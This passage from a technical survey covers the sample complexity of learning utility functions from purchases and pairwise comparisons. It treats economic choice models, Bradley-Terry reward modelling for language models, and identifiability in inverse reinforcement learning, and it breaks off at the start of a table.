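The factor $n^2$ comes from giving every bound its own small share of the tolerated error. This is wasteful because the ratios depend on one another. If chocolate is worth 1.5 times as much as crackers, and crackers twice as much as raisins, then chocolate must be worth three times as much as raisins. Among $n$ goods, only $n-1$ ratios are independent. Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew that the requirement grows at least in proportion to $n$, but did not determine where it falls between $n$ and $n^2$.

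### Learning all the values together

Balcan and colleagues settled the question by treating each shopping trip as a multiple-choice problem. The prices and budget define the problem, and the possible answers are the baskets that use up the budget and contain at most one partly bought good. These answers are enough because at least one of these baskets is always optimal for a buyer with linear utility.

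A linear multi-class rule scores every possible answer with a weighted sum and picks the answer with the highest score. The buyer follows such a rule when choosing a basket, scoring each one by adding up its quantities, weighted by the buyer's values. Each purchase shows that the chosen basket scores higher than all the others. Balcan and colleagues use a support vector machine to find weights that fit the purchases. This standard method picks the weights that make the purchased baskets outscore the others by the widest margin.

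Although there can be an enormous number of losing baskets, checking a set of weights against a purchase requires only the best and second-best baskets under those weights. The second-best basket is quick to find because it differs from the best in only two goods, with some money moved from one to the other.

The bound on the data comes from earlier work by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. In their method, about $n$ of the purchases are enough to determine the learned rule, and Balcan and colleagues show that the support vector machine produces the same rule. The remaining purchases therefore work like a test that the rule has passed, and a rule that was often wrong would be unlikely to pass a long one. This gives

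$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where ε is the tolerated error and δ is now only the probability of exceeding it.

No method can do much better. Suppose the budget is 1, and on the $j$-th price list good 1 and good $j$ cost 1 while everything else costs 10. If the buyer's values are not too far apart, the buyer takes whichever of the two cheap goods they value more. There are $n-1$ such lists, and every pattern of choices fits some linear utility function, so the class of linear utility functions shatters them. Every method therefore needs at least about $n/\varepsilon$ purchases in the worst case. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number needed grows in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$, written $\Theta(n/\varepsilon)$.

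For 10 goods, with ε and δ both at 10 per cent and constants ignored, the pairwise bound is about 6,900 purchases and the newer bound is about 250. For 100 goods, the bounds are about 1.2 million and 2,300.

### What the other formulas require

The same method works for SPLC utility if the observer knows where the segments begin and end. The household's first two loaves and its further loaves then count as two separate goods, each with a fixed value per loaf. If each good has up to κ segments, the household can be treated as having linear utility over up to κ$n$ goods.

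A similar step works for CES utility if the observer knows ρ. For ρ between 0 and 1, the basket with the highest utility also has the highest $\sum_j a_j x_j^{\rho}$, which is a weighted sum of known quantities.

The table gives the number of purchases that is enough to learn each class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the last column, the observer chooses the prices and budgets and wants to learn the utility function exactly. This is possible only if the function's parameters have a limited length, here $b$ binary digits.

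| Utility | Random prices and budgets | Chosen prices and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $n/\varepsilon$ | $nb$ |
| SPLC, up to κ segments per good | $\kappa n/\varepsilon$, if segment lengths are known | $\kappa n b$ |
| CES | $n/\varepsilon$, if ρ is known | 2 |
| Leontief | 1 | 1 |

One purchase is enough to learn a Leontief utility function, because the basket shows the proportions in which the buyer needs the goods. Someone who buys 2 frames and 4 wheels needs two wheels per frame, provided they never buy spare parts. But one purchase can't test the assumption that these proportions are fixed. A buyer who would take more frames per wheel if frames were cheaper could make the same purchase, and the observer would wrongly predict two wheels per frame at every price.

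Knowing the segment lengths also greatly reduces the number of purchases needed. Zadimoghaddam and Roth have a method for separable utility that doesn't need the lengths, as long as each good's value curve is concave and doesn't bend too sharply. It divides the quantity of each good into $k$ steps and compares the value of a little more of one good at one step with the value of a little more of another good at another step. This increases the number of pairs to compare, and $n$ in their bound becomes $n(k+2)$. For 10 goods and 20 steps, that raises the 6,900 purchases to about 6.3 million, whereas the formula for 20 known segments per good gives about 4,600. The method's guarantee is also weaker, because the basket it predicts may differ slightly from the buyer's.

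### When the observer sets the prices

An observer of random purchases has to wait for an informative price ratio, but a seller can set one. Suppose the seller knows that the hiker's value ratio is between 1.2 and 2.0. If the hiker buys crackers at a price ratio of 1.6, the value ratio is at most 1.6. If the hiker then buys chocolate at a price ratio of 1.4, the value ratio is at least 1.4. Each purchase halves the range, so ten more would make it about a thousand times narrower. The seller makes all other goods very expensive so that the hiker doesn't buy them instead.

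CES utility takes only two purchases, even if ρ is unknown. As long as the budget is too small to exhaust the supply of either good, the cook's purchases satisfy

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the cook buys four times as much rice as vegetables when the prices are equal, and equal amounts when rice costs twice as much as vegetables. The first purchase implies that the ratio of the weight on rice to the weight on vegetables is $4^{1-\rho}$, and the second implies that it is 2, so ρ is 0.5. Purchases at random budgets can be less informative. If the cook buys all the rice in the shop, the observer learns only that the cook wanted at least that much.

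Real sellers have less control than this. In *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences*, Amin, Cummings and colleagues (2015) consider a seller who can set prices up to a ceiling but can't choose the buyer's budget. The buyer has linear utility with values on a fixed grid. The seller starts with every price at the ceiling, then lowers the prices of the goods the buyer didn't buy until the buyer buys them. After a number of purchases proportional to $n$, the seller knows the value of every good except those the buyer would purchase at any permitted prices.

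The seller can maximize profit without knowing those values. But they are the values of the buyer's favourite goods, so an observer who wanted to know what the buyer cares about most would lack the most important information.

Amin and colleagues also consider a seller who must predict purchases at prices that someone else sets, possibly to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. PAC guarantees don't apply here because the prices don't come from a fixed distribution. Even so, with high probability, the seller's total number of mistakes is at most proportional to $n^2$.

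All of this assumes that buyers don't try to mislead the seller. Amin and colleagues report that Rachel Cummings, Federico Echenique and Adam Wierman showed that a seller can learn nothing from a strategic buyer unless the buyer's utility is separable.

Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who wants at most $k$ of $n$ items and has no fixed budget. The buyer takes the items whose value most exceeds their price. If the values are whole numbers up to 1,000, binary search takes about 10 purchases per item. For a buyer who wants only one of 100 items, learning each value separately would therefore take about 1,000 purchases.

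Their algorithm needs about 250, ignoring lower-order terms. It first finds the value of one item by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and offers that item for slightly less than its value. It then prices each other item so that about 5 per cent of that item's possible range lies above the price. If the buyer takes the first item, the seller can rule out the top 5 per cent of every other item's range. If the buyer takes another item, the seller knows that its value lies in the top 5 per cent of its range. The seller learns about as much from either outcome, because the first gives a little information about many items and the second gives a lot about one.

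For $k$ much smaller than $n$ and values up to $W$, the number of purchases is about

$$\frac{n \log W}{k \log(n/k)} + \frac{n}{k}.$$

Zhang and Conitzer prove that both terms are necessary. The buyer can choose from only a limited number of sets of $k$ items, which limits how much one purchase can reveal. If one item is worthless and all the others are equally good, a purchase can rule out at most $k$ items as the worthless one.

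They also tested how well an observer can predict purchases at random prices. The simulations covered up to 100 items. In principle, any set of values that fitted 500 purchases would do, and the set their program chose predicted new purchases with less than 10 per cent error in every case. The worst-case theory suggests around 1,000 purchases for 100 items, so fewer can be enough when prices are typical. Since the simulated buyers followed the model exactly, the tests don't show whether real buyers do.

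### Buyers who do not fit the formula

Balcan and colleagues extend their results for linear, SPLC and CES utility to agnostic learning. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of purchases, the learned rule will with high probability be wrong on at most η + ε. As usual in agnostic learning, this takes about $1/\varepsilon$ times as much data. With 10 goods and ε at 10 per cent, the requirement rises from 100 purchases to 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

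The guarantee doesn't limit η. Suppose an observer who assumes linear utility watches the bicycle builder, whose budget is never enough to buy all the frames or all the wheels in the shop. The builder always buys some, but not all, of each. A linear rule always predicts a basket with at most one partly bought good, so even the best linear rule is wrong every time. η is then 100 per cent, and the guarantee places no limit on the observer's error.

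The learned rule also doesn't show why its predictions are wrong. A buyer who makes mistakes and a buyer whose tastes the formula can't express may have the same η. A shop forecasting sales can treat them alike, but someone choosing on the buyer's behalf should correct the mistakes and respect the tastes.

### Enough data but too much computation

Balcan and colleagues' bounds on how many purchases are needed to predict well still hold if the shop sells only whole items or gives discounts for large quantities. In those cases, though, the bounds don't guarantee that a computer can find a good prediction in a reasonable time, even with enough purchases to determine one.

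Removing mistakes from a shopping record can also be computationally hard. If the purchases contain a cycle, the observer may want to discard as few as possible so that some utility function rationalizes the rest. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) shows that a fast algorithm exists for two goods. With three goods the problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. More purchases wouldn't help, because they would only make the problem larger.

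Buyers also have to compute which purchases would maximize their utility. For example, a cook who can afford 20 of several hundred ingredients may want as many as possible that all go together, even though many pairs clash. No known method solves large problems of this kind quickly in every case. If people can't solve them, it seems that economists should not assume that people maximize utility.

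Echenique, Golovin and Wierman argue in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that purchases can never reveal that a consumer's utility function is hard to maximize. If some utility function rationalizes a finite list of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximize.

Such a function can't keep predicting what a cook buys if the cook really does solve puzzles that are hard at the prices that usually occur, because the function would then be a fast way to solve them. If only rare prices led to hard puzzles, the function could still predict well, because a learned function is allowed to fail occasionally.

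### What people can compute

A real cook probably can't find the best set of ingredients either, and will settle for a decent one. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks what people's choices can look like if they have to be computable in a reasonable time. The model is about risky choices, and Chambers and colleagues note that the results on learning from purchases do not carry over to these.

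Camara considers someone who makes many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among hundreds of shares. The choices are tractable if a computer could make them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the options. Suppose they also maximize expected utility, and that it makes no difference to the investor which share a given amount of income comes from. Unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems, the utility function must then have the form

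$$u(x) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n).$$

An investor with this utility function can decide about each share without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. But if the investor cares only about total income, $f$ has to be a straight line, so the investor can't be risk-averse.

When the decisions are not interchangeable, there can be only a limited number of links between them. For example, someone choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat can plan the purchases separately for each possible location and then choose the location.

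Camara's result doesn't contradict that of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, who ask whether some easily maximized function fits a finite list of past purchases. Camara requires one quick procedure to make the right choice from every possible menu.

One might object that a problem can be hard in the worst case but usually easy. Camara's *Tractable Choice* considers someone whose method takes a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest, and who gives up after a minute and picks something suboptimal. This may be sensible, but it doesn't maximize expected utility on every menu, so Camara argues that the objection is really to the usual definition of rationality.

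Insisting on that definition can also lead to bad choices. Suppose someone has 98 ventures and wants at least one to succeed. There are 100 equally likely states of the world, and each venture comes in two versions. The first version succeeds in one state, which is different for each venture. The second succeeds in two states, which are the same for all of them. Someone who adds up the ventures' separate utilities will always choose the second version, because it is twice as likely to succeed. But then all the ventures succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success is 2 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if they had always chosen the first version.

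Camara uses menus of this kind to prove that, for many goals, no tractable way of choosing can both maximize the expected value of some utility function and guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result. A person who gives up on maximizing expected utility can use quick methods that guarantee at least half of the best possible result. In the example, the person could go through the ventures in order and pick whichever version adds more to the overall chance of success. They would choose the second version once and the first version 97 times, which gives a 99 per cent chance of success.

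An observer who assumes that people maximize expected utility may misjudge someone who pursues a clear goal as well as their time allows. More data would not fix this, because no utility function the observer considers would reproduce the person's choices on every menu.

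## Preferences over uncertain outcomes, delayed rewards and pairs of options

Limited computing time is only one reason why people fail to maximize expected utility. They also treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and a delay that starts today differently from the same delay a year from now. Economists have theories that fit such choices, but a theory that can fit more patterns of answers generally needs more answers before it can predict anything. How many more it needs varies enormously between theories.

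### Bets with unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a thought experiment with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, for a prize of 90. Many people choose a bet on red over a bet on black, and many of the same people choose a bet on "black or yellow" over a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know.

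Expected utility theory assumes that the person assigns a probability to each state of the world, here each colour, and chooses the bet with the higher average payoff. Choosing red over black then implies that red is more probable than black. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same amount to the average payoff of both bets, so no set of probabilities can explain both choices.

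Max-min expected utility replaces the single set of probabilities with many. The person calculates a bet's average payoff under each set and judges the bet by the lowest average. If there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the lowest averages are 30 for red, 0 for black, 30 for "red or yellow" and 60 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore fits both choices.

Choquet expected utility gives every event a weight between 0 and 1, but the weight of "A or B" need not equal the sum of the weights of A and B, even when the two can't both happen. For example, someone might give black and yellow a weight of 1/6 each but "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3. If they also give red a weight of 1/3 and "red or yellow" a weight of 1/2, the four bets are worth 30, 15, 45 and 60 to them, in the order above, which also fits the choices.

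To value a bet with several payoffs, the person starts with the lowest payoff, since they are certain to get at least that amount. They then add each increase from one payoff to the next, multiplied by the weight of the event that they get at least the higher payoff. If "black or yellow" has weight 2/3 and "yellow" has weight 1/6, a bet that pays 10 on red, 20 on black and 50 on yellow is worth 10 + 10 × 2/3 + 30 × 1/6, or about 21.7.

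### What the extra flexibility costs

Basu and Echenique calculated the VC dimension of all three theories. They assumed people are risk-neutral, so utility is money and the observer has to learn only their beliefs. If the utility of money were also unknown, all the dimensions would be higher.

| Theory | VC dimension with $n$ states |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | about $n$ |
| Choquet expected utility | between $\binom{n}{n/2}$ and $2^n + 1$ |
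| Max-min expected utility | 2 if $n = 2$, infinite if $n \ge 3$ |

An experimenter could ask whether a person would rather bet on state 1 or state $n$, on state 2 or state $n$, and so on. Under expected utility, every pattern of answers to these $n - 1$ questions fits some probabilities. Basu and Echenique give the dimension as $n$, but it is $n - 1$ because probabilities must add up to 1. Either way, with 10 states, 11 questions are enough to guarantee that some pattern of answers would refute the theory.

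Learning a person's preferences under Choquet expected utility takes more than 250 questions with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. With 10 states, there are 252 events made up of exactly half the states, and with 20 there are 184,756. For each of these events, the person can be asked whether they prefer a prize of 1 if it happens or 0.5 for certain. A larger event must have at least the weight of any event it contains, but no half-sized event contains another. The person's weights for these events can therefore be above or below 0.5 in any combination, so no answer can be inferred from the others.

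Learning to predict a person's choices among bets on 20 states with 1 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,300 answers if the choices follow expected utility, and at least 18 million if they follow Choquet expected utility. These figures come from the formula for sample sizes, ignoring constants.

Max-min is even worse. With three states, we can draw each possible set of probabilities as a point in a triangle, and the person's beliefs as a convex region of the triangle. When offered a bet or a sure amount, the person takes the bet only if it is worth at least that amount at every point of the region, so the whole region must lie on one side of a straight line. We can draw a circle inside the triangle, then draw lines that each cut a thin slice off its edge, without overlaps. Each line corresponds to a question. Whatever the pattern of answers, we can construct beliefs that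 fit by starting with the full disc and removing the slices for the bets that the person takes. There is room for any number of slices, so the experimenter can make arbitrarily long lists of questions that the theory shatters.

With two states, the dimension is finite because the region is an interval, and only its two ends can vary. Basu and Echenique point out that the dimension is also finite if the region has a limited number of corners. An observer who controls or knows exactly how the questions arise may still be able to learn the preferences when the dimension is infinite, since infinite dimension rules out only a sample size that works for every distribution of questions.

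So the theory that Ellsberg's choices refute is easy to learn, but one of the main theories that economists developed to accommodate those choices is not learnable without further restrictions. An observer who adopts a more realistic model of people can therefore lose the guarantee that the model will predict their next choice.

### Rewards at different times

For choices over time, a more realistic model can be almost as easy to learn as a simpler one. Under exponential discounting, each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. Someone who prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow must then also prefer 100 in 365 days to 110 in 366 days. But many people who would take the 100 today would wait the extra day for 110 if both rewards were a year away.

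Under hyperbolic discounting, a person can prefer 100 now to 110 tomorrow, yet prefer the 110 when both rewards are a year further away. The model divides a reward delayed by $t$ days by $1 + \alpha t$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, 110 tomorrow is worth about 92 today, so the person takes the 100 now. With a year added to both delays, the 100 is worth about 1.35 and the 110 about 1.48, so the person waits for the 110. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces a similar reversal by discounting exponentially and multiplying every reward after the first period by an extra factor below 1.

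Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study people who choose between plans that pay some amount in each of $T$ periods. If the value of a reward can fall with delay in any pattern, the VC dimension is between $T - 1$ and $T + 1$. An experimenter could ask someone to choose between 95 in year 1 and 100 in year 2, then between 95 in year 2 and 100 in year 3, and so on. Every pattern of answers is possible, because the drop in value from each year to the next can be steeper or gentler than 5 per cent.

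For all three discounting formulas, the dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, $T$. Under exponential discounting, the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in the discount factor, and the person's answer can change only where the polynomial is zero. Each question's polynomial has at most $T - 1$ zeros, so $n$ questions have at most $n(T-1) + 1$ patterns of answers. Shattering the questions requires all $2^n$ possible patterns. With 100 periods, ten questions have at most 991 patterns, fewer than the 1,024 required, so the dimension is at most 9. With 1,000 periods, it is at most 13.

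Hyperbolic discounting has one unknown parameter, as exponential discounting does, and the quasi-hyperbolic version has two, so both can account for extra impatience about immediate rewards without needing much more data. Max-min expected utility, by contrast, replaces a short list of probabilities with a set of such lists, and that set can have almost any shape. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how much data a model needs, since Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension.

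The saving depends on knowing the formula. If the observer knows only that value falls with delay, the dimension is back to roughly $T$.

An observer who can choose the questions needs even fewer answers. Under exponential discounting, a person's choice between 95 now and 100 next year shows whether their yearly discount factor is above or below 0.95. Each further question can halve the remaining range, however many periods there are.

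### The Bradley-Terry model

Choices between two options are also the main data AI developers use to train reward models for language models. A reward model is usually a neural network that gives each answer a score, meant to reflect how much people like it. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers fit the scores to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

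To link scores to choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes fitting this model as the default way to train a reward model on pairwise preferences. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

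This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, with the reliability β absorbed into the scores.

Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. People then pick the best over the middle one 73 per cent of the time, and the middle one over the worst equally often. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for each of these pairs, and they multiply, so people pick the best over the worst at about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent of the time. If they picked the best over the worst only 60 per cent of the time, no scores would fit all three percentages.

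Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. If people only compared answers to the same prompt, a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show that the first answer was better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it performs in use, and warns against reading its scores as absolute utilities.

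### How many comparisons a linear reward needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. If the true weights are $\theta^*$ and the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons are $\hat\theta$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

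$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted score difference across the pairs that people compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

The number γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible scores widens. If the largest possible score rises from 1 to 5, the number of comparisons that is enough to guarantee the same accuracy rises by a factor of about 870. This is because comparisons reveal little about the size of a score gap when people almost always choose the same answer. People pick the better answer 99.9 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 7, and 99.99 per cent of the time when they differ by 9. It takes thousands of comparisons to tell these two gaps apart.

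The guarantee covers only the kinds of difference between options that appear in the data. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and people only compare answers of equal length. The left-hand side can then be zero even if the weight on length is completely wrong.

This matters when someone uses the scores to choose an answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four options in which picking the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Rating each option by the lowest score consistent with the data, and picking the highest-rated one, makes the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In general, this cautious rule works only if the comparisons cover the features of the best answers well enough.

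### Predicting answers without knowing the weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study both prediction and the harder goal of estimating the weights behind a preference. They assume that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1.

If people answer without error, the number of answers needed to predict their choices with error rate $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $m/\varepsilon$ for $m$ features, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution of questions. But the same answers may not reveal the weights. Suppose a person cares about how light and how quiet a flat is, and in every question the second flat is both lighter and quieter. The observer can predict every answer but can't tell how much light the person would give up for quiet, however many questions of this kind the person answers.

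Errors can supply the missing information. Suppose the second flat is better by 0.9 on light and 0.1 on quiet. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with weights of 0.7 on light and 0.3 on quiet picks it 66 per cent of the time, and someone with the weights reversed picks it 58 per cent. With enough answers, the observer can tell the two people apart. This is how Zhu and colleagues can estimate weights from data that the observer did not choose. The method works only if people make mistakes at the rate the model predicts.

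Errors in people's answers also make prediction harder. If two options differ in score by 0.01, people pick the better one only 50.25 per cent of the time, and it takes on the order of 100,000 answers to be confident which one is better. Ge and colleagues show that learning to predict people's true preferences, rather than the answers they happen to give, cannot be done efficiently if the questions can follow any distribution, because the questions might all be near-ties like this one. It can be done efficiently if the options are spread out well enough.

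An observer who can choose the questions can estimate the weights efficiently, whether or not the answers contain errors. To find out how much someone values light relative to quiet, the observer offers a choice between a flat that is one unit lighter and another that is one unit quieter. If the person takes the lighter one, the weight on light is above 0.5. The next question sets one unit of light against three units of quiet, and if the person chooses light again, its weight is above 0.75. Repeating this for every feature takes about $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions, where m is the number of features and ε is the tolerated error in the weights. For 10 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 80 questions, ignoring constants.

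If people make mistakes, the observer repeats each question and uses the majority answer. A nearly even split is also useful because it shows that the two options are almost equal in value, which directly reveals how the person trades one off against the other. The answers must be independent, but a person who remembers their last answer may repeat it.

Developers put effort into selecting the answers that people compare, so Ge and colleagues suggest that training a reward model is closer to choosing questions than to learning from whatever questions arrive. However, their method needs pairs that differ in exactly the prescribed way. Such pairs are easy to create for imaginary flats, but for a language model someone would have to write two answers whose thousands of internal features differ by specified amounts, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is a challenge.

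### Reward models that are not linear

Real reward models are deep networks that usually learn their features along with the weights. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for deep networks that assumes only that the true reward function is smooth. If $d$ is now the number of inputs and $s$ measures smoothness, the bound on the squared error of the learned rewards shrinks with the number of comparisons $N$ roughly as

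$$N^{-s/(d + 2s)}.$$

With $s = 2$ and 10 inputs, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. With 100 inputs, it takes about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times as much. As with purchases that vary smoothly with prices, smoothness makes learning possible, but as the number of inputs grows it soon becomes too weak to be useful on its own. If reward models learn well from far fewer comparisons, people's preferences over answers must have more structure than smoothness alone.

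Luo and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the answer with the highest learned score, and show that clear preferences also help. If nothing is known about how clear people's preferences are, a squared error of 0.001 in the scores can mean a loss of about 0.1, ignoring constants. If the best answer is clearly better than the others for nearly every prompt, the loss falls towards 0.001, because small errors in the scores rarely change which answer ranks first. In simulations with 10 inputs, the loss grew as the researchers replaced more of the clear comparisons with nearly 50–50 ones.

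A learner that chooses its own comparisons can concentrate on the options that matter. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes present an algorithm for any class of reward functions with bounded values in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026). At each step, the algorithm adds the estimated rewards of each pair of options to a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them, and picks the pair with the highest total. It then discards reward functions that fit the answers too poorly.

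The learner's choices change which questions come next, so VC dimension is not enough to analyse this process. Ben Yahmed and colleagues adapt a measure called the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. They prove that, over a long enough run, learning from comparisons is as efficient as observing the rewards directly.

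This result covers only how far the chosen options fall short of the best one, so the learner may finish with a poor idea of how the worse options compare. It also assumes realizability and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption about choices by letting several imperfect sources supply the comparisons, which adds a term for their imperfection to the bound.

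### Which pairs people compare

A reward model can learn much more from one set of comparisons than from another of the same size. If people compare jokes only with jokes and recipes only with recipes, the data may not show how any joke ranks against any recipe. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low if two candidate reward functions can agree on the compared pairs but differ on the answers the observer cares about. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity and holds for any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one.

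They tested the idea on four public datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each and used them to train a linear reward model on features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four reward models on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. The margin in the table is the size of the score differences in the learned reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
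|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity emphasize safety, and the models trained on them did worst on general questions. SHP had the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback did better by combining fairly high connectivity with the largest margin. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so accuracy measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

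Which pairs people compare matters even more if no set of scores fits their choices. Suppose people pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, as three equally large groups with different rankings might. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. If nobody compares A with C, the best-fitting model scores A above B and B above C, and predicts that people will pick A over C 80 per cent of the time, when they actually do so 33 per cent of the time.

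Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's choices, averaged over the pairs in the data. They checked this with simulated choices, half of which they altered so that no scores could fit them. After about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the choices that followed the model and 6.6 points for the altered ones. The learned scores were about equally close to their target in both cases, so most of the remaining error on the altered choices came from the model's inability to fit them.

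## Reward functions behind a sequence of actions

People often choose an action for what it makes possible later. An employee who turns up every morning to a dull job may like the routine or may be waiting for a promotion. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers rewards from behaviour, has to separate the value of an action in itself from the value of what it leads to. Observing behaviour in one environment generally isn't enough to do this, but observing it in a few different environments sometimes is.

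### The rewards that fit a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the environment, including where each action leads, and the agent's discount factor. The observer also knows the agent's policy or has records of the agent following it. The task is to find a reward function that makes this policy optimal. Many reward functions do, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

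A constant reward function fits any behaviour, because if every step earns the same reward, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Economists rule out constant utility functions by assuming that people want more of every good. Sequential tasks usually allow no similar assumption, because their states have no natural order from less to more.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's description of everything that fits, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ list the reward in each state, let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

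$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent can never increase this total by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The reward functions that meet these conditions form the feasible reward set.

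Suppose Cleo divides her time between home, a café and a park. From home she can go to the café or the park, and from either she can stay another hour or go home. Her reward depends only on where she is, and each hour of delay halves its value. The observer sees that she goes from home to the park and stays there, and that if she starts the day in the café, she stays in the café.

Since Cleo picks the park over the café when she leaves home, the park must be at least as good as the café. Leaving the café would mean spending an hour at home and then staying at the park. With her discounting, that is worth the same as staying at a place valued halfway between home and the park. Since she doesn't leave, the café must be at least that good. If we set home to 0 and the park to 1, the café can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Watching her for another year wouldn't narrow the range, because she would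 do the same things.

### Ambiguity that other environments can remove

If Cleo's rewards are 0, 0.7 and 1, then 10, 17 and 20 describe her equally well. The two sets differ only in their zero point and unit, so she would behave the same way in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. It doesn't matter for predicting Cleo's behaviour or acting on her behalf, but comparing her rewards with another person's would require a common unit.

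They call the uncertainty about the café experimental unidentifiability, because a new environment can reduce it. Suppose Cleo is in the café and an experimenter offers her a gamble that keeps her in the park for ever with probability 0.75 and at home for ever otherwise. If she accepts, the café is worth at most 0.75, and if she then refuses the same gamble with the probability lowered to 0.625, it is worth at least 0.625. Chambers and colleagues use the same method to fix the utility of money.

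One environment can offer such a gamble in every state at once. An experimenter who can create any environment and see the agent's whole policy in each therefore needs only on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough: about 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the others between them. The constant reward still fits the agent's behaviour after all these experiments. Amin and Singh set it aside because an agent with a constant reward could behave in any way.

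Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes where only the walls could change. The agent's reward was 10 in one of 100 squares, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. From a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. One of their examples shows why moving the walls helps. An agent that always walks to square x may or may not care about square y, which it passes on the way. If the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent then stops at y, the observer learns that it does care about y, and roughly how much.

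### Different rewards for every step, the same ranking of policies

Cleo's reward depended only on where she was. Many more reward functions are possible if each step between places can have its own reward. Ann and Ben live in the same town as Cleo and discount future rewards in the same way.

| Step | Ann's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
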